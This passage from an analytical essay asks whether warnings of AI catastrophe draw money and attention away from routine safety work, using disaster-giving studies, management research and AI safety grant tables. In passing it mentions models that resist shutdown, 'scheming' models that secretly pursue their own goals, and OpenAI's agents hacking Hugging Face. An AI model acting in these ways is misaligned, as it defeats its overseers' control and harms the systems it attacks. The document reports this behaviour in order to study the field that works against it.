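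Political campaigns may fare worse after a disaster. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues compared gifts to the American Red Cross with political donations in the United States. In the six weeks after a foreign disaster, Red Cross gifts rose by 34.9% and political donations fell by 18.8%. These percentages refer to different totals, so they don't show how many cents campaigns lost for each dollar the Red Cross gained. Six weeks is also too short to tell whether the political donations were lost or only delayed, since British donors took more than twice that long to return to their usual habits.

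The wider research is inconclusive. Deryugina and Marx note that in many laboratory experiments a chance to give to one charity reduces gifts to others, but that field studies disagree. They quote a 2019 review that calls the evidence "decidedly mixed". In one survey, almost 80% of American households said that their disaster giving had not affected their other gifts, but people may not like to admit that it had.

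AI safety has few funders, and they are wealthy and deliberate. In some respects, the donors in these studies resemble those funders more than students in a laboratory do. About 30% of American households itemise their donations for tax purposes, and they account for about 84% of individual giving. Deryugina told the Illinois News Bureau that most American giving comes from wealthier people. Just over half of the British account holders were among the top tenth of the country's donors.

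Even so, the median account holder gave £450 a year, and someone giving that much can find another £50 after seeing an earthquake on television. A foundation with an annual budget of $50 million and a committee that ranks proposals against one another may have a nearly fixed pool for the year, even if its board would agree to a bigger budget for the next. When a field depends on a handful of funders, an average response is little help in predicting what happens to it, because one foundation's decision could outweigh all the others.

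Tornadoes and earthquakes also leave victims whom donors can help immediately. An AI failure that hurt identifiable people might prompt similar generosity, but a warning about extinction is more like a request for flood defences.

### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined whether Americans reward presidents for such defences. They collected results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties, and added up federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each vote. This spending included relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county that always votes for one party could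 not distort the result.

When the government raised disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness did not detectably increase the party's vote.

Yet by Healy and Malhotra's estimate, preparedness was a bargain:

1. When preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower.
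2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so 1% of it is $6.7 million.
4. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives about $7.37 of damage prevented for each dollar, within a single four-year cycle.
5. Flood defences last longer than that. With interest at 4% a year and wear at 6%, the benefit in each cycle is worth about 68% of the benefit in the one before, and the sum over all future cycles is about $15.

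The standard error in the first step is so large that the final figure could plausibly be as low as $3 or as high as $27. The figure is also an average, and if officials had already paid for the most urgent projects, the next dollar would prevent less damage than earlier ones did. Anyone who argues that routine AI safety work deserves more money because past work was effective faces the same difficulty.

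In Healy and Malhotra's more detailed results, voters rewarded only relief that the government paid directly to individuals. Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Voters may be responding to a cheque they notice rather than to the drama of a rescue. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would reward it in that form. Healy and Malhotra also had no measure of media coverage, so they could not test whether voters overlook preparedness because newsrooms do.

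Their spending figures bear on both explanations for neglect. These are federal dollars per person in the three years before each election, adjusted for inflation:

| Election | Relief | Preparedness, without the firefighter grants | Preparedness, with the firefighter grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
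| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

Spending on preparedness for natural disasters never rose above $1.59 per person, even before the attacks of September 2001 made terrorism a priority. That fits the view that governments neglect prevention even when no dramatic risk competes with it.

After the attacks, spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell by two thirds. Healy and Malhotra think this happened because priorities shifted towards terrorism, which makes it the clearest case here of money moving from dull work on floods and earthquakes to a more frightening danger. But the government also gave fire departments large new grants, mostly because of terrorism, and these more than doubled total preparedness spending. Many of the things the departments bought could also be useful in a flood or an earthquake. Whether terrorism crowded out preparedness or increased it therefore depends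 partly on whether one classifies spending by the danger named in the budget or by the kind of work, and the same is true for AI safety. Spending on natural disaster preparedness had also fallen by more than a quarter between the 1988 and 1992 elections, long before the attacks, so nobody can be sure what the government would have spent without them.

Disasters can also bring money to unglamorous work. In January 2005, California's water department described the flood risk in the state's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". Little happened until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Supporters cited Katrina and the state's unsafe levees in their ballot argument. A majority of Los Angeles County voters backed the measure, although most of the work would not directly affect them.

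Interest faded quickly in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern, though part of that drop may come from asking for one priority instead of two. In 1965, Hurricane Betsy had led to a federal programme to improve the city's levees, with completion planned for 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived. Alarm can start a long project, but the project still needs funding after the alarm fades. Bonds help because voters approve the money while they still care.

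More recent research challenges the idea that voters are indifferent to prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators typically underestimate public support for preparedness and think people care more about relief. This need not contradict Healy and Malhotra, since people can favour flood defences when asked and still choose a president for other reasons. Either result would leave prevention short of money, because voters don't reward it or because politicians believe they won't.

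Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) covers a study whose researchers attribute voters' opposition to missing information or misconceptions, not to a lack of experience with disasters. If living through a disaster doesn't make people want to prepare for the next one, hearing about a possible AI disaster may not either, unless the speaker also explains what preparation would achieve. California's campaign explained this by recalling the flood and pointing to the levees.

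If Healy and Malhotra are right, a politician who funds the testing of AI models can expect few votes for it, regardless of what the public has heard about extinction. But AI companies do much of this testing themselves, and their managers aren't elected.

### How skipped improvement creates emergencies

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains how competent managers come to neglect prevention without deciding to. The article, whose title comes from an engineer at a car company, draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, oil, chemicals and telecommunications.

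Repenning and Sterman treat an organisation's capability, such as the reliability of its machines, as a stock. Improvement work adds to it, and wear and staff turnover reduce it. The neglect then develops in steps:

1. Performance falls short of its target, perhaps because a machine has broken down.
2. Managers put pressure on people to work harder, and overtime closes part of the gap.
3. When people have no more hours to give, they cut maintenance, training and documentation to make time for urgent work.
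4. Output rises at once, because a machine rarely fails on the day somebody skips its maintenance.
5. Weeks or months later, more machines break down. The gap opens again, and people now have even less time for the maintenance that would close it.

Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Managers find it hard to see because of the delay between the third step and the fifth. In one of their examples, a manager pressures employees to each do six more hours of work a week. Employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement. The manager sees all six hours but not where they came from, and so overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When breakdowns increase months later, the manager concludes that employees are slacking again.

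This example, with invented numbers, shows how a single bad week can use up all of a security team's time for prevention. The team has 400 hours a week and normally spends 300 on incidents and 100 on prevention, such as patching software and checking who has access to what. This is just enough prevention to keep the number of incidents steady. Each hour of prevention below 100 adds 0.2 hours of incident work to every later week, and each hour above 100 removes the same amount. In week 1, a crisis takes an extra 50 hours, which the team finds by cutting prevention in half.

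| Week | Hours on incidents | Hours on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 50 |
| 2 | 310 | 90 |
| 5 | 317 | 83 |
| 10 | 343 | 57 |
| 14 | 389 | 11 |
| 15 | 400, with more waiting | 0 |

The crisis lasts only a week, but the skipped work leads to ten extra hours of incidents in week 2. The team takes those hours from prevention too, which causes more incidents in week 3, and so on. The team could get back to normal with 60 hours of overtime in week 2, but it would need 258 by week 10.

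This process can start without a dramatic story about the future. The crisis in week 1 could be a product launch, a break-in, or a board that has just read a warning about extinction and wants a report by Friday. In that last case, prevention would keep shrinking long after the warning had left the news, and few people would connect the two. But in Repenning and Sterman's cases, the pressure came from production targets, cost cuts and deadlines, which are also common at AI companies.

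Companies that depend on last-minute rescues tend to promote the rescuers, who then favour people like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that the company's culture rewarded heroes, adding, "Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten." Engineers whose systems never fail have no rescues to cite when they seek promotion.

Getting out of the trap is possible but makes things worse at first, because a machine has to stop before anyone can service it. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants were available for 10–15% less of the time. A team there turned a computer model of the problem into a game in which employees ran an imaginary plant and saw the results of skipped maintenance within hours instead of years. Direct maintenance costs fell by an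 average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not.

BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which managers accepted because they had seen it happen in the game. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, and saved $1.5 million a year. The team's members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years.

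The comparison at Du Pont is suggestive, but nobody assigned the programme to plants at random, and early adopters may have had better managers. At Lima, many experienced people left when BP announced it would close the refinery, and those who stayed had a strong reason to make it work. The butane repair is more convincing because it is so simple. People put it off for eight years because they believed they had no time for improvements, not because a fashionable project had taken the $5,000.

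Of all the evidence from outside AI, this may apply best to AI companies, because it concerns how staff divide their time under pressure and doesn't depend on who the donors are. A wealthy funder could help a laboratory or non-profit out of the trap by paying for the months in which results get worse, but would have to resist withdrawing the money when that happens.

### Rewards for work that somebody can count

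Even when there are no emergencies, staff can neglect prevention because their employer rewards other work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores as its motivating example. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching what the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing. Some teachers went further, and in 1989 one in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers.

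In a simple form of the model, an employee divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer can measure only the first, and imperfectly, so the measure is x = t₁ + error. The employee's pay is

w = αx + β

where β is a fixed wage and α is the bonus for each unit of measured work. Both tasks also have a personal cost to the employee in time and tiredness. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work willingly, so this cost only begins to rise beyond that point. The employee keeps adding effort to t₁ until a little more would cost as much as the bonus it earns. Extra effort on t₂ earns nothing, so the employee stops as soon as it becomes a burden. If time spent on one task makes the other more tiring, a higher bonus raises t₁ and lowers t₂.

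Suppose an engineer at an AI company has two jobs. One is to find new ways of making a model misbehave, which the company counts. The other is to keep hundreds of old safety tests working, which it doesn't. The engineer responds to a bonus for each new discovery like this (again, the numbers are invented):

| Bonus | Hours finding new failures | Hours maintaining old tests | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
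| None | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Small | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| Large | 36 | 12 | 48 |

With the large bonus, the engineer works eight more hours a week, and the work the company counts rises by 80%. If an hour spent finding new failures is worth $100 to the company and an hour of maintenance is worth $250, the total value of the engineer's week falls from $7,000 to $6,600, before subtracting the bonus. If an hour of maintenance is worth only $150, the total rises from $5,000 to $5,400. In this example, the bonus does harm whenever an hour of maintenance is worth more than twice as much as an hour spent finding new failures. The company can't tell from the figures it collects whether the bonus does harm, because they show the same increase in both cases.

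Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an employee who doesn't mind how they divide their effort between tasks. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all their effort to it. If the unmeasured task is vital, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even when the employer can measure the other task well. They suggest this is why contracts for work on private homes seldom reward builders for finishing on time. A homeowner can check the completion date much more easily than the quality of the work.

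The effect reverses when one task makes the other easier, and rewards for exciting work then increase dull work too. For example, if the engineer turned each newly discovered failure into an automatic test, and this made the old tests simpler to maintain, a bonus for discoveries would also increase maintenance.

Another remedy is to divide the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should generally give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measurable tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others. An AI company could have a team that only maintains tests. But Repenning and Sterman's cases suggest that a manager who is short of people in an emergency may take them from that team.

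The model is theoretical, and the evidence presented for it is mainly about sales staff and fast-food restaurants. Applied to AI safety, it doesn't always predict a shift towards dramatic work. Prestige can act like a bonus, so if colleagues and funders admire research on superintelligence more than a well-kept set of tests, the tests may suffer. But bugs fixed and tests passed are much easier to count than progress towards controlling a machine that doesn't exist yet. A company that paid staff by such counts would draw them towards the routine work that is counted, and away from both speculative research and routine work that isn't. Long grants without targets avoid this distortion because they work like a fixed wage.

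## Where AI safety money has come from and what it buys

A few wealthy donors pay for most of the AI safety work done outside companies and governments, and most of them started giving because they feared catastrophe. If catastrophe narratives pull money towards routine safety work or away from it, these donors' grant lists should show the effect. But the lists are limited evidence, because funders usually publish an organisation's name and the amount it received, not what it did with the money.

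### The donors

The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Chief executive Alexander Berger recalled in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that AI safety seemed weird to other people ten years ago. Coefficient funded it anyway because it was "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

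Coefficient Giving's spending has grown very fast since then. According to its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed more to AI safety in August 2026 than in all of 2025. The post attributes the growth to rapid progress in AI, the soaring revenue of AI companies and a wish to prepare the field for new donors. It does not list public alarm as a reason, which is evidence against the idea that public attention drives funding, at least for this donor, which feared catastrophe years before the headlines of 2023.

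Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has operated since 2019. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists most of the grants recommended in the 2025 round. Tallinn also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint safety body, now runs that fund and described its latest grants in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

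Two much larger sources are new. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and that Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the promised 5% is worth about $75 billion.

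The amounts below are not comparable with one another, because only some of them are money that anyone has spent:

| Source | Amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2024 | $168 million | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Commitments expected by the end of the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.33 million | Recommended; $6.15 million already paid |
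| AI Safety Fund, since 2023 | Over $10 million | Raised |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | Announced for one research programme |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $130 billion | Value of its shares, for all causes |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | About $75 billion | Value of promised shares, for all causes |

Money that a funder has committed may not pay anyone's salary for years. Coefficient's 2026 figure includes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for the laboratory Redwood Research. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, $9.71 million depended on other donors also giving.

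The two largest amounts may fund little AI safety work. Anthropic told Olson's outlet, Axios, that its safety research would stay inside the company, and named AI's effects on jobs as one possible focus of the fund. The OpenAI Foundation has a programme called AI resilience, but Fortune (2026) describes it as focused on "new challenges that inevitably arise from more capable AI", which could mean a theory of superintelligence or better hospital software.

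Other donors pay for work on AI's social effects. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M* describes a $500 million coalition of funders whose programme covers the social and political response to AI but not technical safety. Governments also contribute, and Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. But Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

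The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on testing and securing their own models. Most routine safety work probably happens inside those companies, so the grant lists can show what donors funded but not how much routine work exists.

### Sorting the grants by kind of work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations from its 2025 round is the best one to classify, because it covers most of the round and gives an amount for each of its 88 recommendations. But it describes the purpose of nearly every grant as "general support", so any classification has to be based on what each organisation mainly does.

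The sample here is every listed recommendation of at least $500,000. There are 25 of these, and they add up to $22.8 million, about two thirds of the round. Each organisation's whole grant goes into one category, according to this rule:

- **Public communication and advocacy:** it mainly tries to change what the public or legislators think, through books, journalism, polls, demonstrations or campaigns.
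- **Policy:** it mainly studies or drafts rules for governments and companies.
- **Research on future systems:** it mainly works on, or trains people to work on, problems expected in AI more capable than today's.
- **Routine safety work:** it mainly tests, attacks, monitors or repairs models that already exist, whatever danger it has in mind.

| Kind of work | Organisations | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
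| Public communication and advocacy | AI Futures Project, AI Policy Institute, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CivAI, Encode | $7.95 million | 35% |
| Policy | RAND's technology and security centre, Foundation for American Innovation, Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford China Policy Lab, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $4.41 million | 19% |
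| Research on future systems | PIBBSS, ACS Research, Eisenstat Research Program | $2.31 million | 10% |
| Routine safety work | Palisade Research, FAR.AI, METR | $2.60 million | 11% |
| Other or unclear | SecureDNA, Lightcone Infrastructure, SecureBio, Metaculus, Ovelle Bio, Medronho | $5.55 million | 24% |

Several of these placements are debatable. Palisade tests how existing models hack computers or resist being shut down, which is routine work by the rule above, but it does so largely to alert officials and the public. If it counts as communication, the routine share falls to 6%. SecureDNA screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous sequences, which is unglamorous work but concerns biology rather than AI. If SecureDNA and SecureBio, which works on similar dangers, count as routine safety work, the routine share rises to 21%. MIRI spent most of its history on the theory of superintelligence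 before it turned to campaigning, and moving it out of the communication category would cut that category's share from 35% to 28%.

Whichever of these choices is made, a donor who fears catastrophe gave more to persuasion than to testing. The gap is wider when only guaranteed money is counted. The fund offered some grants as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give, and applicants who accepted such a pledge improved their chances. Matching pledges made up about 80% of the money for the three routine organisations, compared with 26% for the seven in communication and advocacy. Without outside donors, the routine organisations would have received about $525,000 in total.

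The AI Safety Fund's latest grants look very different. The fund published titles for 11 projects, which together received more than $5 million, so one can classify the projects themselves. Eight test or monitor AI models. These include automated red-teaming for biological risks, evaluations of AI agents' hacking abilities and a benchmark for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. Two projects study how groups of AI agents might be supervised or might punish one another, so they fit better under research on future systems. The last uses AI to detect biological threats. None is policy or advocacy work, mostly because the fund had asked for proposals on specific technical topics.

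One of the eight shows why the danger named in a grant is a bad guide to the work it funds. Apollo Research received money to build monitoring software, though the danger it monitors for sounds dramatic. That danger is "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate.

Coefficient matters far more than either fund. The four AI safety grants named in its post total about $308 million, nine times the whole Survival and Flourishing round. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for "rigorous alignment research". Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that draws other mathematicians into AI safety. Both grants fund research on future systems. Redwood mostly does such research too, and counting its full $70 million grant brings the category to 78% of the total. Epoch, with $68 million,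 combines tests of existing models with data and economics.

Coefficient chose these four grants to illustrate its growing ambitions, so they are not a representative sample of its giving. The announcement was unlikely to include a small grant for maintaining a set of tests, for example. The four grants do show that Coefficient's largest grants go mostly to research rather than publicity or routine work.

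Better spending accounts from grantees would show more about what the money buys than better lists of grants from funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, one of the three organisations the table classes as routine, planned to expand its research staff from 15 to more than 30, open a policy research division, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold an extra annual workshop. Its researchers work on making models harder to attack, but also on whether models might deceive people. No public record divides the $30 million among these activities. Classifying the funding properly would require spending by project, payment dates and the applications that funders rejected.

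### What $2.879 billion can show

Critics of the field usually cite a single total. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a small circle of philanthropists had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new estimate of $2.879 billion for organisations concerned with that risk. It combines past grants, transfers and projections.

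Weiss-Blatt's total is plausible. Coefficient's commitments for 2024 and 2025, plus the $1 billion it expects for 2026, come to about $1.52 billion, slightly more than half of that total. The estimate is good evidence that people who worry about extinction can draw on billions of dollars.

The estimate is given to four digits, but its inputs aren't that precise. Transfers are easy to count twice. The AI Safety Fund raised more than $10 million and has passed over $5 million of it to its latest grantees, so adding the fund's income to its grantees' income would turn $10 million into more than $15 million. Tallinn's contribution to that fund could also be counted under both Tallinn and FAR.AI. Projections are uncertain because donors can change their minds, and one expected year of giving by Coefficient equals more than a third of the estimate.

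The more serious limitation for the question of crowding out is that the total groups organisations by what they worry about, so it doesn't show how much money paid for catastrophe narratives. METR, which tests AI models, and MIRI, two of whose leaders wrote a bestseller predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone, can both count as organisations concerned with existential risk. A total also can't show what the donors would have funded if they had feared something else. Moskovitz and Tuna might have spent the money on malaria, and routine AI safety work would then have got none of it.

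A report by the Bull Moose Project, a political group, gives even larger totals. It claims that a network around Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post that discusses the report, calls the New York Post's account of those figures deceptive. It is hard to see how the $5.9 billion could all have been spent on AI, since Coefficient has given away about $7 billion in its entire history, according to Smith, and is a major funder of global health and animal welfare. According to the Bull Moose report, $611 million went to political candidates, undisclosed political groups and AI safety organisations combined.

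### Whether frightened donors paid for practical work

The counterargument is that fear of catastrophe led to more routine safety work, because frightened donors paid for practical things that nobody else would fund. Redwood Research is the best example. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in Redwood as one of two outside organisations to analyse the breach, and this kind of analysis is among the most routine kinds of safety work. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and Berger told Smith that it "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

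Berger runs the organisation that made the grant, so he is hardly neutral, but the claim is believable. Redwood specialises in AI control, which means designing safeguards that would hold even if a model were trying to get around them. Few businesses had a reason to pay for that before models could act on their own. It is less clear that the investigation depended on Redwood. OpenAI could have hired a commercial security firm, and the investigation would still have happened, with less expertise and independence.

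Redwood is also a counterexample to Korman's account of people who lose interest in security because they expect extinction. Some people in the field may have abandoned containment, as Roon's remark suggests, but the field's largest funder takes extinction seriously and is paying more than $70 million to Redwood, which became known partly for its research on control.

The AI Safety Fund provides more mixed evidence. It chose its 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, which suggests that researchers wanted to do more testing than existing funders would pay for, though some of the rejected proposals may have been bad. Four AI companies helped to start the fund, so fear of catastrophe doesn't fully explain why it exists, because companies that sell AI models to hospitals and banks also have commercial reasons to want better tests.

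Tallinn's investments follow a similar pattern. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that Tallinn's investment firm backed a London start-up that raised $2.2 million. The start-up's tool searches for mathematical proofs that a piece of software obeys its safety rules. This is unglamorous work with obvious everyday uses, and Tallinn, who is funding it, is among the people best known for worrying about extinction. But a second investor joined the round, so the company might have raised the money without him.

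The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round shows how advocacy might take money from testing. Each of the twelve people who evaluated applications estimated how much good the next dollar would do at each organisation, and how quickly that value would fall as the organisation received more. Software then divided the money using these estimates. With a fixed budget, a persuasive new campaign group would take dollars from the organisations where the next dollar was judged least valuable, which could include a group that tests models.

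The budget was not fixed, however. The fund expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million and ended up recommending $34.33 million. Tallinn gave more when the evaluators found more that they liked, so funding a campaign group did not necessarily leave less for a testing group. The exception was the panel assigned to fairness, a subject closer to current harms. It recommended $1.8 million, below the fund's estimate of $2 million to $4 million, while the panel assigned to freedom recommended $14 million against the same estimate. Applications aimed at fairness still did well with the other panels and received $14.3 million in total, although most of that went to applications that also aimed at freedom.

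Coefficient's total budget has also grown. According to Berger's annual letter, it gave more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and Smith reports that it is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. If the figures use the same accounting, giving to causes other than AI safety will rise from roughly $650 million to $1 billion, even as AI safety's share rises from about a third to about half. This makes a fixed pool of money unlikely, but it doesn't show whether funding for routine work within the AI budget has grown.

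People are scarcer than money in AI safety. Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its own work and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries so that they can compete for talent. It is also looking for people to found new organisations, especially among the staff of leading AI companies. Suppose an engineer who maintains a company's safety tests leaves to start an alignment institute with one of these grants. Grant lists would show the new money for AI safety, but not that the company has one person fewer to maintain its tests. If dramatic projects crowd out routine ones, this seems the most likely way.

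The evidence so far suggests that dramatic risk narratives have brought money into independent testing and control research rather than crowding it out. Donors who feared catastrophe paid for a good deal of both, and it is hard to name another funder who stopped paying because of those donors. The evidence is much weaker for routine work inside companies, because a company doesn't need donors to fund its software patches, and a list of grants would not show whether it neglected that work.

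### Whether talk of catastrophe attracts investment

Marcus more broadly accuses people who warn of extinction of helping AI companies more than safety. He argues that a decade of their warnings has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more with each new warning, and he calls this concentration of power dangerous in itself. He adds that none of the safety research these people sponsored has produced a demonstrated, working solution to the core problem.

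Nearly all routine safety work would fail that last standard, whoever paid for it. Nobody expects a test suite or an incident report to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence. A critic who wants more attention to present dangers should be willing to count finding and fixing a fault as a success.

The claim about investment deserves more attention, because even a small effect would involve a huge amount of money. If warnings of extinction had raised Anthropic's value at its flotation by 1%, they would have added $15 billion, about five times Weiss-Blatt's total for the whole field. But Marcus offers no evidence of any effect. Investment and warnings rose together in 2023, but, as Swoboda and colleagues argued, the success of ChatGPT can explain both. By 2026 investors also had a much more obvious reason to buy, because the companies' revenues were growing at an unprecedented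 rate.

The claim should soon be easier to test. While Anthropic was private, its valuation changed only when it raised money, at most every few months. Its shares now have a new price every trading day. A researcher could list prominent warnings of catastrophe before looking at the prices, then check whether Anthropic's shares rose more on those days than other technology companies' shares did. The researcher would have to exclude warnings that came with a new model, because investors might be reacting to the model.

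In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers a different accusation, that the companies stage their warnings. He lists three versions: the warnings advertise a powerful product, distract from present harms, or persuade governments to ban everyone except a few trusted companies. Ahmed (2026) had made a version of the third in September, arguing in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* that AI firms use unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals.

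Alexander considers all three versions clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or more. Several people gave up large sums of money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million. Alexander also shows that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

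This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence against every kind of opportunism. A company can believe a warning and still choose when to repeat it, or support the version of a law that hurts its rivals most. Its marketing department also may not share its chief executive's sincerity.

It also does little to answer Marcus's argument. Marcus accepts that at least some of the companies really believe what they say. He objects to the effects of the warnings, and a sincere warning can attract investors just as well as a cynical one. Alexander comes closer to answering him when he argues that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb. If warnings are bad for business, they can't be what made the companies rich. The warnings have done some harm, since Olson describes sharp criticism from the White House of the movement to which many of Anthropic's founders have ties. Share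 prices might help show whether that harm outweighs any benefit with investors.

Even Alexander's history of Amodei gives Marcus some support. Amodei worried about superintelligence for years, worked on safety at OpenAI, fell out with colleagues over how to avoid an arms race, and co-founded Anthropic, now one of the richest AI companies. Tallinn, whose grants pay for warnings of extinction, led the first large investment in Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in the hope of influencing its approach to safety. In these cases, fear of catastrophe led people to put money and talent directly into AI companies, with no need to impress venture capitalists. Google and others would still have built powerful AI, so these cases show that fear helped particular companies, not that it enriched the industry as a whole.

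Some of that wealth is now due to return to safety work. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. Berger thinks new AI fortunes could add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, though nobody knows how much of it would go to safety. An organisation that depends on such donations has a reason to hope that the companies' share prices keep rising, which is a conflict of interest if its job is to report when a company's latest model is unsafe.

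## How safety researchers have chosen their problems

Although donors decide which organisations to fund, researchers usually choose their own problems. They consider the size of a danger, but they may also prefer a problem they can solve, one their colleagues admire or one they find fascinating. A catastrophe narrative could influence any of these preferences without affecting budgets, so it helps to look at how particular lines of research began and what became of them.

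### From *Superintelligence* to a cleaning robot

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could ruin humanity by pursuing a badly chosen goal. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had helped to found, invited AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *2015 a year in review*, relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference. By the end, essentially everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial.

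The letter was far milder than the book. It was about how people could enjoy AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls, and it came with a list of research priorities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the first drafts of both the letter and the list with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Elon Musk, who attended the conference, then gave $10 million for research. Bostrom's ideas influenced much of this, but the researchers signed a bland letter, and Musk said he gave the money because leading AI researchers were calling safety important.

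CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Price and Connelly helped to run, announced at the start that most of Musk's money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as law, ethics and economics. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants. The grants totalled about $7 million according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, but $6.5 million according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

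The largest recommended grant, $1.5 million, was for a strategic research centre under Bostrom. A smaller one went to MIRI for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. But the same programme also paid for some unglamorous projects that would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. André Platzer proposed to extend a tool for proving that software is safe, which engineers had already applied to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Fuxin Li wanted to know why image-recognition networks make mistakes when a picture is changed too slightly for people to see. Thomas Dietterich planned to build systems that notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation and ask a person for help.

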